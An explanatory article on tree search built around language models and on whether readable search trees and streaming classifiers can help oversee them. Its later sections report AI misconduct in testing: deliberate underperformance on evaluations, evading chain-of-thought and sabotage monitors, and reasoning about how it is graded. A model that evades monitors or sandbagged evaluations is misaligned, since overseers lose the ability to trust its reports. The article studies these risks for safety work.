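# Inspecting and pruning explicit search trees built around language models

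## How a program searches over a language model's partial answers

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In ordinary use it does not revise earlier tokens, so a poor opening stays in the answer. Tree search adds a conventional computer program that uses the model to generate several possible next steps. The program scores and records these steps, chooses which to extend, and can return to an earlier point when a path goes wrong. The idea is older than language models. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon treated problem solving as search through a tree of partial solutions from the 1950s on, and game-playing systems such as AlphaZero, which mastered chess, shogi and Go, also rely on tree search.

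The record is a *search tree*. Each *node* is one partial answer, linked to the partial answer it extends. The root is the user's question, and a node together with everything that extends it is a *branch*. The designer chooses how much text goes into one node. *Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Barth and colleagues, 2025), a blueprint for building such systems, allows anything from a single token to a whole segment of text. Smaller nodes give the program more points to intervene but require more computation.

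Because the program stores partial answers as text, a person or a second model can read them while the search is running. In principle, that reader could stop the program from completing a harmful partial answer.

### The generator, the evaluator and the search rule

A tree-search program has three parts. The *generator* is the language model that proposes next steps from a node. The *evaluator* scores nodes for progress on the task. The *search rule* uses those scores to choose which node to call the model on next.

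In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 to act as both generator and evaluator, with no extra training, and used standard search algorithms as the search rule. They call each step a "thought", which should be small enough for the model to produce several different ones and big enough for it to judge how likely each is to lead to a solution. One of their test problems is the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with ordinary arithmetic, using each number once, to reach 24. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Each thought in this game is one intermediate equation, so the tree is three levels deep.

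At the root the program shows GPT-4 the four numbers and asks for possible first equations. It then takes each proposal, shows GPT-4 the numbers that remain, and asks whether they can still reach 24. The model tries a few sums, applies some common sense about numbers that are too big or too small, and answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The program asks three times per proposal to smooth out chance. One plausible first round, with the last column worked out by hand:

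| First step | Numbers left | Verdict | What the arithmetic gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | sure | (10 − 4) × 4 = 24 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | sure | (13 − 9) × 6 = 24 |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | maybe | no combination reaches 24 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | impossible | no combination reaches 24 |

The program converts the verdicts to numbers and keeps the five best nodes at each level. Once the list holds five better candidates, the program drops the node that begins with 4 + 9, along with every equation that would have followed from it. This is called *pruning*, and it means the search does no more work on the branch and cannot return it as an answer. The node that begins with 10 − 9 cannot reach 24 either, but the evaluator has not ruled it out, so it may survive another round and waste some calls. The node that leaves 4, 4 and 10 leads to 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves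 4 and 6, and then to 4 × 6 = 24.

On 100 of the harder games from a puzzle website, GPT-4 succeeded 4% of the time when it wrote out a single chain of equations and 74% of the time with the tree. About 60% of the single chains had already failed after the first equation. The tree uses many more calls, but that does not explain all of the gap. When Yao and colleagues sampled 100 chains per game and counted a success if any chain was right, GPT-4 succeeded on 49% of the games. The Game of 24 also suits the method unusually well, because it has at most 36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888 routes, which ordinary code could enumerate, and a half-finished game is either solvable or not. On grade-school word problems, where GPT-4 was already strong, a simple version of the tree raised accuracy from 86% to 90%.

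Evaluators also cut branches they should have kept. For five-by-five crosswords, the same team used *depth-first search*, which follows the most promising word until the evaluator rates some remaining clue impossible to fill, then cuts that branch and steps back. GPT-4 sometimes labeled a clue impossible in a correct grid because the answer was a rare word. For example, it treated "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", as a misspelling of "agenda". Without pruning, the share of correct words fell from 60% to 41.5%, so pruning helped on balance. But the unpruned search found the correct solution to four of the 20 puzzles, three of which the pruned search could not solve within its limit of 100 steps.

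### Best-of-N and beam search

The simplest tree has one level. In *best-of-N*, the program samples N complete answers to the same prompt, scores each, and returns the highest-scoring one. These N answers are the root's children. A safety check can reject any of them, but only after the model has written them all in full, so the check cannot save work by stopping an answer partway.

*Beam search* works through the tree level by level. At each level, the program extends every node it holds, scores all the extensions, keeps the best b and discards the rest. As Wei, Zhang and colleagues point out in their August 2026 survey, *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, the Game of 24 procedure above is a beam search with b = 5. Its success rate was 74% with b = 5 and 45% with b = 1. The program never returns to a discarded node, so a single low score early on can permanently eliminate a partial answer.

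### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) keeps its nodes and revises their scores as evidence comes in. It repeats a four-phase loop a few dozen to several thousand times per problem.

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program moves down the tree, at each node choosing one child by a formula, until it reaches a node that it has not yet extended.
2. Expansion. The generator proposes next steps from that node, and the program adds them as children.
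3. Simulation. The program finds out how promising the new material is. In the original method it runs a *rollout*, a quick completion from the node to the end, and scores the result. Many systems for language models skip the rollout and ask a trained network for an estimate.
4. Backing up. The program passes the resulting score up the path to the root and updates the average of every node on the way.

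The classic selection formula, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), gives each possible step a from node s the score

Q(s, a) + c · √( ln N(s) / N(s, a) )

and picks the highest. Q(s, a) is the average score that the step has earned so far, N(s) is the number of visits to the node, N(s, a) is the number of times the program has taken this step from it, and c is a constant that sets how adventurous the search is. The left-hand term favours steps that have done well. The right-hand term favours steps that the program has rarely tried, and it shrinks with each visit.

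In the same game, suppose a trained network scores unfinished nodes between 0 and 1, while a simple arithmetic check gives finished equations 0 or 1. The program has visited the root ten times. It has taken the step 13 − 9 = 4 four times, with an average score of 0.50, and the step 10 − 9 = 1 six times, with an average of 0.60. The second step is a dead end, so the network's scores for it are too high. With c = 1, the UCT score of 13 − 9 is 0.50 + √(2.30 / 4) = 1.26, and that of 10 − 9 is 0.60 + √(2.30 / 6) = 1.22. The program therefore chooses 13 − 9, despite its lower average, because it has tried that step fewer times. There the generator proposes 10 − 4 = 6, a rollout finishes with 4 × 6 = 24, and the check returns 1.

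The program then uses the new score to update the averages along the path back to the root. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, write the update as a running mean, which multiplies the old average by the old number of visits, adds the new score, and divides by the new number of visits. For the step 13 − 9 this gives (0.50 × 4 + 1) / 5 = 0.60. The root's average moves from 0.56 to (0.56 × 10 + 1) / 11 = 0.60. One good completion has raised the right branch's average to match the wrong branch's, and the next selection favours the right branch again.

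Wei and colleagues recommend keeping the maximum rather than the average for code, where one program that passes its tests is enough, and the minimum for tasks that combine document retrieval with reasoning, where one bad step invalidates the whole chain. The choice would also matter for harm, because one dangerous completion in ten barely changes the average.

Most recent systems replace UCT with a variant called PUCT, in which the bonus for rarely tried steps becomes

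c · P(a | s) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

where P(a | s) is the probability that the generator itself gives to the step. The search then looks first where the model was already inclined to go, and a step that the model considers unlikely has to earn attention slowly. When the budget runs out, AlphaZero-style programs favour the step with the most visits.

The search rule can strongly affect accuracy even when the model and evaluator stay the same. Ugadiarov and colleagues trained Llama2-7B, a small open model from Meta, on grade-school maths problems and on the Game of 24, and used a trained network as the evaluator. On the Game of 24, best-of-32 reached 54.1%, while AlphaZero-style search with a similar number of tokens reached 84.3%. On the maths problems, the tree search scored only slightly higher, 56.7% against 53.4%, and used about twice the tokens. When they raised the budget further,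 its accuracy on the maths problems fell to 53.6%. In the trees that led to wrong answers, they found that the program had kept returning to the same few candidates. To fix this, they used Sequential Halving, which gives each candidate at the root the same number of simulations, drops the weaker half and repeats. With eight candidates and 24 simulations, the eight get one simulation each, the surviving four get two each and the last two get four each. This raised accuracy on the maths problems at the large budget to 58.4%.

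### What supplies the scores

Search programs use several kinds of evaluator. In prompted self-evaluation, a language model, often the generator itself, judges the node in words, as GPT-4 does in Tree of Thoughts. An *outcome reward model* is trained to score finished answers and is of little or no use before an answer is finished. A *process reward model* is trained to score intermediate steps. A *learned value function* estimates the average score of the finished answers that an unfinished node will lead to. An exact checker runs or verifies the candidate and returns pass or fail. A proof checker determines whether a proof is valid, but a test suite determines only whether the code passes those tests. Many systems combine evaluators, for instance by taking a weighted sum of a value estimate, a step score and a final score, with fixed weights.

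Wei and colleagues find that search helps most when the final answer can be reliably checked, with reported gains of 10 to 40% over plain decoding in mathematics and programming. It adds little on open-ended tasks where nobody can verify the answer. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use search to find safe answers, because there is no proof checker for harm.

### Where explicit trees are in use

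Theorem proving is the clearest case. Lean is a programming language for mathematics whose small core program, the kernel, checks every completed proof. *Aristotle* (Harmonic Team, 2025) describes a system that solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with machine-verified proofs. The system uses a separate solver for plane geometry outside Lean and searches for proofs of other problems in Lean. Each node in this search is a Lean state, which consists of the goals left to prove and the facts available. A step is a fragment of Lean code, the selection rule is a form of PUCT, and a single large model serves as both generator and value function. The program merges states that differ only superficially, which turns the tree into a graph.

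Aristotle can also cut a branch with certainty, whereas GPT-4's label of "impossible" in the Game of 24 is a guess. For each single open goal, Aristotle's search may try to prove the goal's negation. If it succeeds, the goal is false and nothing below it in the tree can prove it.

*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents an open system of the same type, built around a model with only 1.7 billion parameters. The system solves 79.9% of the 244 problems in miniF2F-test, a standard set of competition-style mathematics, given 32 attempts at each problem and 8,192 simulations per search. Only steps that Lean executes successfully enter the tree, and the program can log every model call and every step it tries. A step in the tree may still have put off an obligation, so when the search marks a tree as solved, the program replays the whole proof from the start and has Lean check it independently.

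Outside mathematics, Wei and colleagues list SWE-Search and SWE-Debate, which use MCTS to work on faults across whole code repositories, and APRMCTS, which repairs programs. They also list SELA, a system for machine-learning engineering whose tree holds alternative ways to build a model from data. Several other agents on their list use tree search to plan their clicks through websites, which markedly improves their results on the WebArena and VisualWebArena test suites. These systems date from 2024 and 2025.

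Many systems don't use explicit trees, even in theorem proving, so any safety benefit from a readable tree is limited to the systems that build one. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes trained step-by-step models paired with tree search as the first approach to automating Lean proofs, and contrasts it with a more recent approach that gives a general-purpose model access to Lean's tools without further training. Besta and colleagues similarly distinguish explicit reasoning models, which search outside the network, from implicit ones, such as Alibaba's QwQ, in which any search happens inside the weights. They add that training can move explicit search into the weights.

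### The safety argument

The case for readable trees as a safety measure starts from a remark at the end of *Tree of Thoughts*. Yao and colleagues say that their method improves "the interpretability of model decisions and the opportunity for human alignment" because its partial answers are in readable language. The paper's experiments measure success at puzzles and writing, so they do not test this claim. Besta and colleagues also credit explicit search with greater interpretability.

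Turning this into a working safeguard requires adding a *safety scorer*, a model that scores nodes for harm separately from the evaluator's score for progress. The argument depends on all five of its premises.

1. The nodes are readable: their text tells a reader what the branch is really doing. Two of the theorem provers already strain this. Aristotle's model runs a hidden chain of thought before each step, which is not accessible afterwards. And Wang and colleagues found that as training went on, their model made fewer explicit search decisions and packed more work into each one, so the tree had fewer places to look.

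2. A safety scorer can judge a node before the answer is complete. In the Game of 24 the numbers left on the table settle whether a branch can succeed. Half of an essay or half of a program may be harmless or dangerous depending on what comes next.

3. The program can cut a bad branch in time, and the cut holds. For a written answer, "in time" means before the user sees it; for an agent on a live website, it means before the click. Holding is a separate problem, because different branches can arrive at the same place. A program that cuts 13 − 9 at the root can still get to the numbers 4 and 6 by starting with 10 − 4.

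4. The price is bearable. Search already costs far more than writing one answer, and a safety scorer adds its own work at every node it reads.

5. Nothing important hides in the evaluator. It decides which branches grow, so it shapes the answer as much as the generator does. But a learned value function leaves only a number beside each node, and a reader who understands every word in the tree may still have no idea why the search preferred one branch to another.

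## What a visible node shows and what it leaves out

The claim that a search tree is visible can mean four different things, and a tree may satisfy some of them and fail others.

- Logging: the program stores the node's text and its link to the node it extends.
- Readability: a person who reads the node, along with the path that leads to it, can tell what it proposes.
- Faithfulness: the text reflects what produced the next step. If the text had been different in some relevant way, the next step would have been different too.
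- Completeness: the tree contains all the search that took place, including options that the model tried out and dropped.

Logging takes little extra work in a tree-search program, because the program already stores the text it needs to extend. A complete record is harder to get, even in the Game of 24. When GPT-4 judges whether 4, 4 and 10 can still reach 24, it tries a few calculations in its reply before giving a verdict. These calculations are a small search, but they are not nodes in the tree. A program could also save the replies, which anyone auditing the search would want.

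Smaller nodes make the log more complete, but each node becomes harder to assess. If each node adds a single token, the log contains all the text the model writes. But a reader cannot assess a node that adds only "the" or an opening bracket, and a thought of 100 tokens becomes a chain of 100 nodes. Some of the model's work still stays hidden, because the network runs a full pass of calculation to produce each token, and that calculation is not written out as text.

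Very large nodes have the opposite problem. Wei and colleagues describe systems such as LLaMA-Berry, in which every node is a complete solution and every link is a rewrite. Each node is easy to read, but unless the program also keeps the critique that led to each rewrite, the reader has to guess why the model made the changes.

### The case for readable scaffolds

The most developed arguments that readable text makes AI systems safer are about *scaffolds*, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model and give it memory, tools and goals. A tree-search program is one kind of scaffold.

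Seth Herd wrote *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* when AutoGPT was new. AutoGPT was an early scaffold that had GPT-4 set its own subgoals and pursue them in a loop. Herd argues that people can inspect such systems' goals and much of their planning because both are in ordinary language. The code can also make the system check its plans against its goals, and call in a person when a plan might break an ethical goal or remove the system from human control. Herd considers the biggest advantage practical. He expects developers to build scaffolds anyway because they are useful, whereas most of the other promising approaches he knows of would require developers to change how they train models.

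Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the argument a philosophical basis in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*. Their language agents keep files of sentences that act as beliefs, desires and plans, and the program determines the role of each sentence. The program puts the stored plan into the prompt for the model's next action, so the plan helps determine what the agent does. This is a stronger claim than saying that the model describes its plan accurately. Nobody can read the underlying network, but people predict one another from beliefs and aims without reading neurons.

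They think the effect on safety is large. They start from Joe Carlsmith's estimates, which imply a roughly 10% chance that humanity loses control of artificial general intelligence with catastrophic results, given that someone builds it. Their more cautious illustration lowers this to 1.9%. But the reductions they apply are their own judgments, based on the ease of giving agents goals in plain language as well as on readability.

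The language model does a great deal of computation inside each call, and none of it appears in the agent's files. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini raise this problem by imagining a future "GPT-10" that has developed goals of its own and writes a plan for a Valentine's Day party that secretly serves those goals. They reply that nobody tells the model its outputs are driving an agent, so it has no incentive to mislead. They add that its weights do not change while the agent runs, so any plan that outlasts a single call has to go into the agent's memory, where people can read it. A more familiar model such as GPT-4 could also grade every plan for danger, and the program could block those that fail.

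The reply about incentives is less convincing now. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the company's most capable broadly deployed model, has a section on "verbalized metagaming". This means that the model's written reasoning before its answer considers how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. A model that reasons like this could well infer that a search program is scoring its proposals, even if the prompt doesn't say so.

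The argument from memory is better, and it also applies to tree search. Kang, Teh and Lee (2026) point out in *LinTree* that search programs usually show the model only the path to the current node. Two calls therefore share only stored text, and any message from one to the other has to be in that text, openly or in code. This is a limited guarantee, because the same weights may form the same plan afresh in every call without any message, and the argument places no limit on what the model can work out within one call. Herd acknowledges that nobody knows how much processing lies behind each string of text, and that the text could come to differ deceptively from the processing.

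### Does the text drive the choice?

A thought can be clear, relevant and sensible without having influenced what came next. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 sometimes wrote reasoning to support an answer the prompt had hinted at, but never mentioned the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who discuss this finding, did not see the effect when they tried similar prompts on GPT-4, and were not much worried by it.

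Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) have since run a larger and more direct test, reported in *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*. They held a four-in-a-row tournament among 27 models, on a board of four rows and nine columns where a player may put a piece on any empty cell. Many of the players were *reasoning models*, which write a long *chain of thought* before they answer. In a chain of thought, a model may list candidate moves, the opponent's likely replies, its own answers to those, and so on. The team obtained complete chains of thought from 14 of the models, 9,696 in all, and used GPT-5 to convert each one into a search tree.

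The question was which parts of the tree best predict the move that the model finally plays. To answer it, the team gave every board position s a score h(s), based mainly on how many unfinished lines each player has, and then computed the value of a position as

V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · (best value among the next positions in the tree)

where "best" means the highest value if the model is to move and the lowest if the opponent is. A position at the end of a line simply keeps its own score. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the deeper positions count. Suppose that move A leads to a position worth 5, but the opponent's reply brings it down to −3, while move B leads to a position worth 2 that stays at 2. With γ = 1 the model should play B. With γ = 0 it looks only at the position right after its own move and plays A.

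The best-fitting γ was close to zero for every model. A formula that ignored everything beyond the first move predicted the models' choices better than one that used the whole tree. On turns where only one formula predicted the choice correctly, it was the first-move formula 1,236 times and the full-tree formula 512 times.

Prediction alone does not establish what caused the moves, so Chen and colleagues also deleted paragraphs from three models' chains of thought and had each model choose again.

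| What they deleted | Share of moves that changed, by model |
|---|---|
| The concluding paragraphs only | between 0.0% and 2.1% |
| Also the longest discussion of a move not chosen | 1.2%, 0.0%, 0.4% |
| Also the whole discussion of the chosen move | 32.0%, 38.8%, 60.2% |
| As above, but keeping paragraphs on the chosen move and its immediate consequences | 4.1%, 2.5%, 4.5% |
| As above, but also keeping the deeper paragraphs | 3.7%, 2.1%, 2.4% |

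Removing the written discussion of the chosen move often made the model play a different one. In 40 to 68% of turns, though, it still played the same move, perhaps because the description of the board at the start was enough. The deeper look-ahead, which a reader might take for the real reasoning, contributed almost nothing to the choice.

The deeper text may have influenced the decision before it was deleted, because a paragraph about the move itself may contain a verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead. The study also covers only one game, and its models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, it is a clear case of a sensible-looking search tree giving a misleading account of a decision.

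In Monte Carlo tree search, ordinary code passes scores up the tree, so what happens deep in a branch affects the choice between nodes through arithmetic. The program's choice is therefore faithful to the recorded scores by construction, which is an advantage of explicit search over a chain of thought.

This does not extend to the text the model writes, because the generator may or may not use the text in the path when it proposes the next step. A developer could check with the same kind of experiment, by changing or removing one node's text, generating its children again, and comparing the results. Stored nodes make this easy, but a fair comparison needs several samples because a language model can give different continuations even when nothing has changed.

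### Search inside a single call

A node's record is hardest to make complete when the generator is a reasoning model. According to the Astra system card, OpenAI trains its reasoning models to "try different strategies" and recognise their mistakes before they answer. One call from the search program can therefore contain a whole search, but the node records only the result.

Chen and colleagues had a person transcribe by hand a sample of 140 chains of thought from the four-in-a-row data. The models had considered 800 candidate first moves in these, or almost six per turn. A tree that stored only the moves they played would have left out more than four in five of these candidates.

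The developer of a search program often can't store the model's full reasoning, which leaves gaps in the tree. For 13 of the 27 entries in the tournament, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the team could get only a summary of the reasoning, without the intermediate steps.

Even a complete chain of thought can be hard to read as a search. A model may write that it will try a different approach without saying which earlier point it is returning to. Kang and colleagues tested whether it helps to state that point. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model from Alibaba, on written records of searches through three kinds of puzzle: rearranging stacks of blocks, crossing a grid with obstacles, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares. One version of the record gave only each action and the resulting state. The other also numbered every state and added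 a *parent pointer*, the number of the state that each step started from. With each version, they trained the model first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions and deducted a small amount for every extra search step.

For comparison, they built an outer search program that used the same small model as its evaluator. The evaluator received only the current state, a possible action and the goal. Each cell below gives the share of puzzles solved and the average number of search steps.

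| Method | Blocks | Grid | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written search, no pointers | 97.3%, 8.25 | 94.9%, 14.80 | 85.9%, 63.54 |
| Written search, with pointers | 100%, 7.31 | 100%, 14.28 | 89.6%, 52.82 |
| Outer search program | 99.8%, 8.56 | 100%, 16.99 | 99.1%, 64.08 |

Without pointers, the model solved fewer puzzles than the outer program, even though it had access to its entire search so far. In 71% of the Sokoban puzzles it failed, its record already contained a route to the goal, but it wrote out the wrong plan. With pointers, this share fell to 45%.

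Pointers also let an outside program check the search while the model is writing it. In Sokoban, the checker needs the positions of the boxes to determine whether a push is legal, and without pointers it can't reliably determine which state the model has returned to. With illegal actions blocked this way, the model with pointers solved 98.9% of the Sokoban puzzles in an average of 54.70 steps, about matching the outer program's success rate in fewer steps. A safety check inside a chain of thought would need the same information to identify where a branch begins before cutting it.

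The experiment used one small model and puzzles whose states fit on a single line, so its results may not carry over to open-ended reasoning. It also did not measure faithfulness. The deduction for extra steps could make inspection harder, because it rewards a model for settling a choice without writing down the alternatives. A shorter record may therefore mean that the model searched better or that it left more of its search unwritten.

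How much a monitor can learn from a chain of thought has become less certain in 2026, though earlier results were fairly encouraging. OpenAI reported, from 13 evaluations in 24 environments, that monitoring a model's reasoning is far more effective than monitoring its outputs alone. Separately, it found that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, which makes it harder for them to deliberately hide something there.

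According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra on September 3, the model is better at controlling its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations undetected and could sometimes get past the monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

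OpenAI notes that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety and security restrictions in its alignment evaluations overall. The company still monitors all use of the model with tools outside OpenAI, but concludes that developers also need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

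Forkast, a trade publication, reports that the model's measured control over its chain of thought is 60.9%, up from 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It links the loss of legibility to "recurrent depth", a design in which a network runs some of its layers several times before producing a token. OpenAI's overview doesn't mention this design. If the report is right, even a tree of one-token nodes would leave out more of the model's computation than before.

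These results concern a model's own chain of thought, not a tree built around it, but they are relevant to how finely a designer should divide the work. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and it infers that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. Tree search breaks a hard problem into small steps, and each step may be easy enough for the model to solve without writing anything revealing, even if the whole problem is not.

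### How much of a tree a person can read

Suppose the search tree for a single question has a depth of four, with five children per node. Below the root there are 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 nodes, which contain 78,000 tokens at 100 tokens each. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is 58,500 words, or roughly four hours of reading at 240 words a minute.

Real programs usually fill in only part of the tree. A beam search that keeps five nodes at each level generates 5 + 25 + 25 + 25 = 80 nodes, which take about 25 minutes to read. But Wei and colleagues report that Monte Carlo tree search in mathematics typically uses 16 to 128 rollouts and trees 8 to 20 steps deep. If each of 128 rollouts adds five children, the tree has 640 nodes, which take more than three hours to read. Nobody could read that much while a user waits for an answer, and a reader can only stop a branch in time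 by reading it while the search is running.

Herd accepts the point and expects capable scaffolds to produce transcripts that exceed human ability to read them, "let alone human inclination". He says other tools will have to pick out the dangerous parts. In practice this means a second model reads the tree and a person reads what it flags.

The second model will also make mistakes. In the four-in-a-row study, GPT-5 had a fairly easy task, since it only had to list moves with explicit coordinates from text that nobody had written to mislead it. It matched the human transcription exactly in 75% of the 140 sampled cases. Most of its errors were small, typically a single node, and the larger ones came in the longest chains, which contained 40 to 60 nodes. With an explicit search tree, the second model doesn't have to do this work, because the program already has the links between nodes, but it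 still has to judge what the nodes mean, which is harder.

A person who wants an explanation may not need the whole tree. In the example above, the path to the final answer is only four nodes long, or 400 tokens. That path is the natural thing to show a user, but it omits the alternatives, so it can't explain why the program selected one step over another.

In Monte Carlo tree search, the stored statistics can explain why the program chose one step over another. In the Game of 24 example, the averages and visit counts fully explain why it chose 13 − 9 over 10 − 9, but not why the evaluator gave high scores to a dead end.

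The finished tree no longer contains the values that led to that choice. The next update made the two averages equal, so someone who looked only at the final values would think the program had chosen between two equally good steps. The program therefore has to log every selection and update as well as every node. With that log, an auditor can replay the search, remove a branch and see whether the program would have chosen differently. The replay is exact until it reaches a node that the original search never extended. From there the auditor has to call the model again, and the result is only an estimate.

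## Scoring the safety of an unfinished branch

A safety scorer can answer two different questions about an unfinished node: whether the text is already harmful, and how harmful the answers that grow out of it are likely to be. In the language of reinforcement learning, a score for the text as it stands is a *reward*, and a forecast of the average score of its finished versions is a *value*. If r gives a text a harm score between 0 (harmless) and 1 (harmful), the value of a node s is

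V(s) = E[ r(finished answer) | s ]

where E stands for the average over all the ways in which a model might finish the text, each weighted by its probability.

*RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) uses the words "Robbing is" as an example and gives two harmless endings, "illegal" and "a serious offense". But the same words could also begin "Robbing is easiest just before closing time", followed by more advice. "Robbing is" contains nothing harmful yet, so its reward score is 0 whatever comes next, but its value depends on the model that writes the ending. Suppose someone has asked how to rob a shop. A model with thorough safety training might give advice in 2 of 100 completions, for a value of 0.02, while a model without that training might do so in 40 of 100, for a value of 0.40.

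The value also gives the chance of harm when the model finishes the text once, at random, whereas a search program chooses among several endings. Suppose a node has a value of 0.10, and the program samples ten endings from it and keeps the one its evaluator scores highest. The chance that at least one ending is harmful is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the evaluator gives more detailed answers higher scores and the harmful ones are the most detailed, the program will return a harmful answer about 65% of the time from a node that looked fairly safe.

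### Reward models trained on finished answers

The text of an unfinished node is a *prefix* of every answer that extends it. The easiest way to score a prefix is to run an existing reward model on it. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) show why this can go wrong in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*.

A reward model usually learns from pairs of finished answers in which people preferred one to the other. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss,

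−log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

where r is now a score for quality and σ squashes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one 0, σ gives 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If the scores are the other way round, the loss is 2.13. The formula contains only the scores of finished answers, so it puts no constraint on the scores of prefixes. Rashid and colleagues prove that a model can minimise this loss perfectly and still give prefixes any scores at all. In their example, every prefix gets 0 and the real score appears only with the last token. A search that relied on this model would get no guidance until the answer was complete.

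The theorem describes an outcome that training allows. Real networks usually do better, because they apply some of what they have learned about finished answers to unfinished ones. But when a network gives a prefix the wrong score, nothing in its training corrects the error.

As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues propose training on prefixes too, with each prefix inheriting the label of its full answer. The same harmless opening will then count as preferred in one pair and as rejected in another, but with enough data the contradictory labels average out. Rashid and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that people would prefer the first one's full answer to the second's. A prefix's score therefore behaves like a value, averaged over the endings in the training data.

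To test this, they used reward models to steer GPT2-large, a small early model, one token at a time as it summarised Reddit posts. A separate reward model then graded 100 finished summaries. When the program always took the highest-scoring token, summaries guided by the prefix-trained model averaged 2.06, compared with 1.57 for an earlier method that used a model trained on finished answers. On dialogue with Llama-2-7B, however, GPT-4 preferred the prefix-guided answer to the best of ten complete answers in only 36% of cases, with 11% ties. Best-of-N selection avoids the problem of scoring prefixes because it scores only complete answers. These tests measured general quality and did not measure harm separately.

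### Rollouts as training targets

A more direct way to learn a value is to sample endings and score them. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) trained a safety classifier called StreamGuard this way in *Predict, Don't React*. For each prefix in their training data that needed a forecast, four language models wrote four endings each. An existing classifier scored the 16 finished answers for harm, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average score. If four of the 16 endings are clearly harmful and the rest clearly harmless, the target is 0.25. Once trained, StreamGuard forecasts harm in one pass, without sampling endings.

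One example is the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so a classifier that looks for harmful content may pass it. The prefix's value is high if most of its likely endings are harmful.

Other developers label prefixes differently. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a classifier from Alibaba that marks each token as safe, unsafe or controversial as the answer is generated. According to Kavumba and colleagues, its training data marks the first token at which the answer has become unsafe and labels all earlier tokens safe. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers instead give every prefix the label of the final answer. Kavumba and colleagues object that this marks a word like "The" as unsafe whenever it opens a harmful answer. The objection is weaker than it looks, because a classifier trained on thousands of answers that start with "The"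 will learn what share of them were harmful. Rollouts give a less noisy target for each prefix, and they let the developer choose which models write the endings.

That choice changes the classifier's behaviour, as the table below shows for versions of StreamGuard with different training targets. The first three columns cover 813 harmful answers in which annotators marked the sentence where the harm begins. "On time" means that the classifier flagged the answer by the end of that sentence. The last column gives the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flagged, in a test set where these answers share much of their vocabulary with harmful ones.

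| Source of the training target | On time | Late | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, endings by Llama 3 8B | 93.8% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 5.2% |
| Average, endings by Qwen2.5 7B | 85.9% | 6.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Average, endings by four models | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| Worst ending by any of the four | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% |

The classifier trained on Qwen's endings flagged harm later and missed more of it, possibly because Qwen more often switched to a refusal partway through, which would make a dangerous opening look safer. Training on the worst ending instead of the average caught more harm but also flagged more harmless answers.

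A developer who replaces the generator may therefore need a new safety scorer. Rashid and colleagues point out that value functions trained on one model's rollouts need fresh rollouts and retraining for each new model. Mixing endings from several models, as Kavumba and colleagues do, makes the scorer less dependent on any one of them, but it gives no information about how an unfamiliar generator will behave.

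### Classifiers that read an answer as it streams

Most of the evidence on how well a model can judge unfinished text comes from chat products, which show users the answer as the model writes it. The usual measure is F1, which combines the share of harmful answers a classifier flags with the share of flagged answers that are actually harmful. A perfect score is 100.

Kavumba and colleagues compare classifiers with 8 billion parameters on six test sets. The version of Qwen3Guard that reads finished answers averages 83.6, and the version that reads token by token averages 80.4. StreamGuard, which uses forecasting, averages 81.9. Judging unfinished text lowers the average by about three points here, and forecasting recovers roughly half of that loss. These scores count an answer as flagged if the streaming classifier raises an alarm at any point, so they don't measure how early the alarm comes.

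The timing results in the table above do measure that, but they overstate how well the classifiers do, because annotators marked the first sentence in 91% of the 813 answers. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), which presents another streaming classifier, finds the same weakness in typical test data, where nearly every harmful answer is harmful from its first token. A classifier can therefore score well by judging only the user's prompt. High accuracy on such data is weak evidence that a classifier can catch a branch that starts innocently and turns harmful at its sixth step, and a search program needs a safety scorer most for branches like this.

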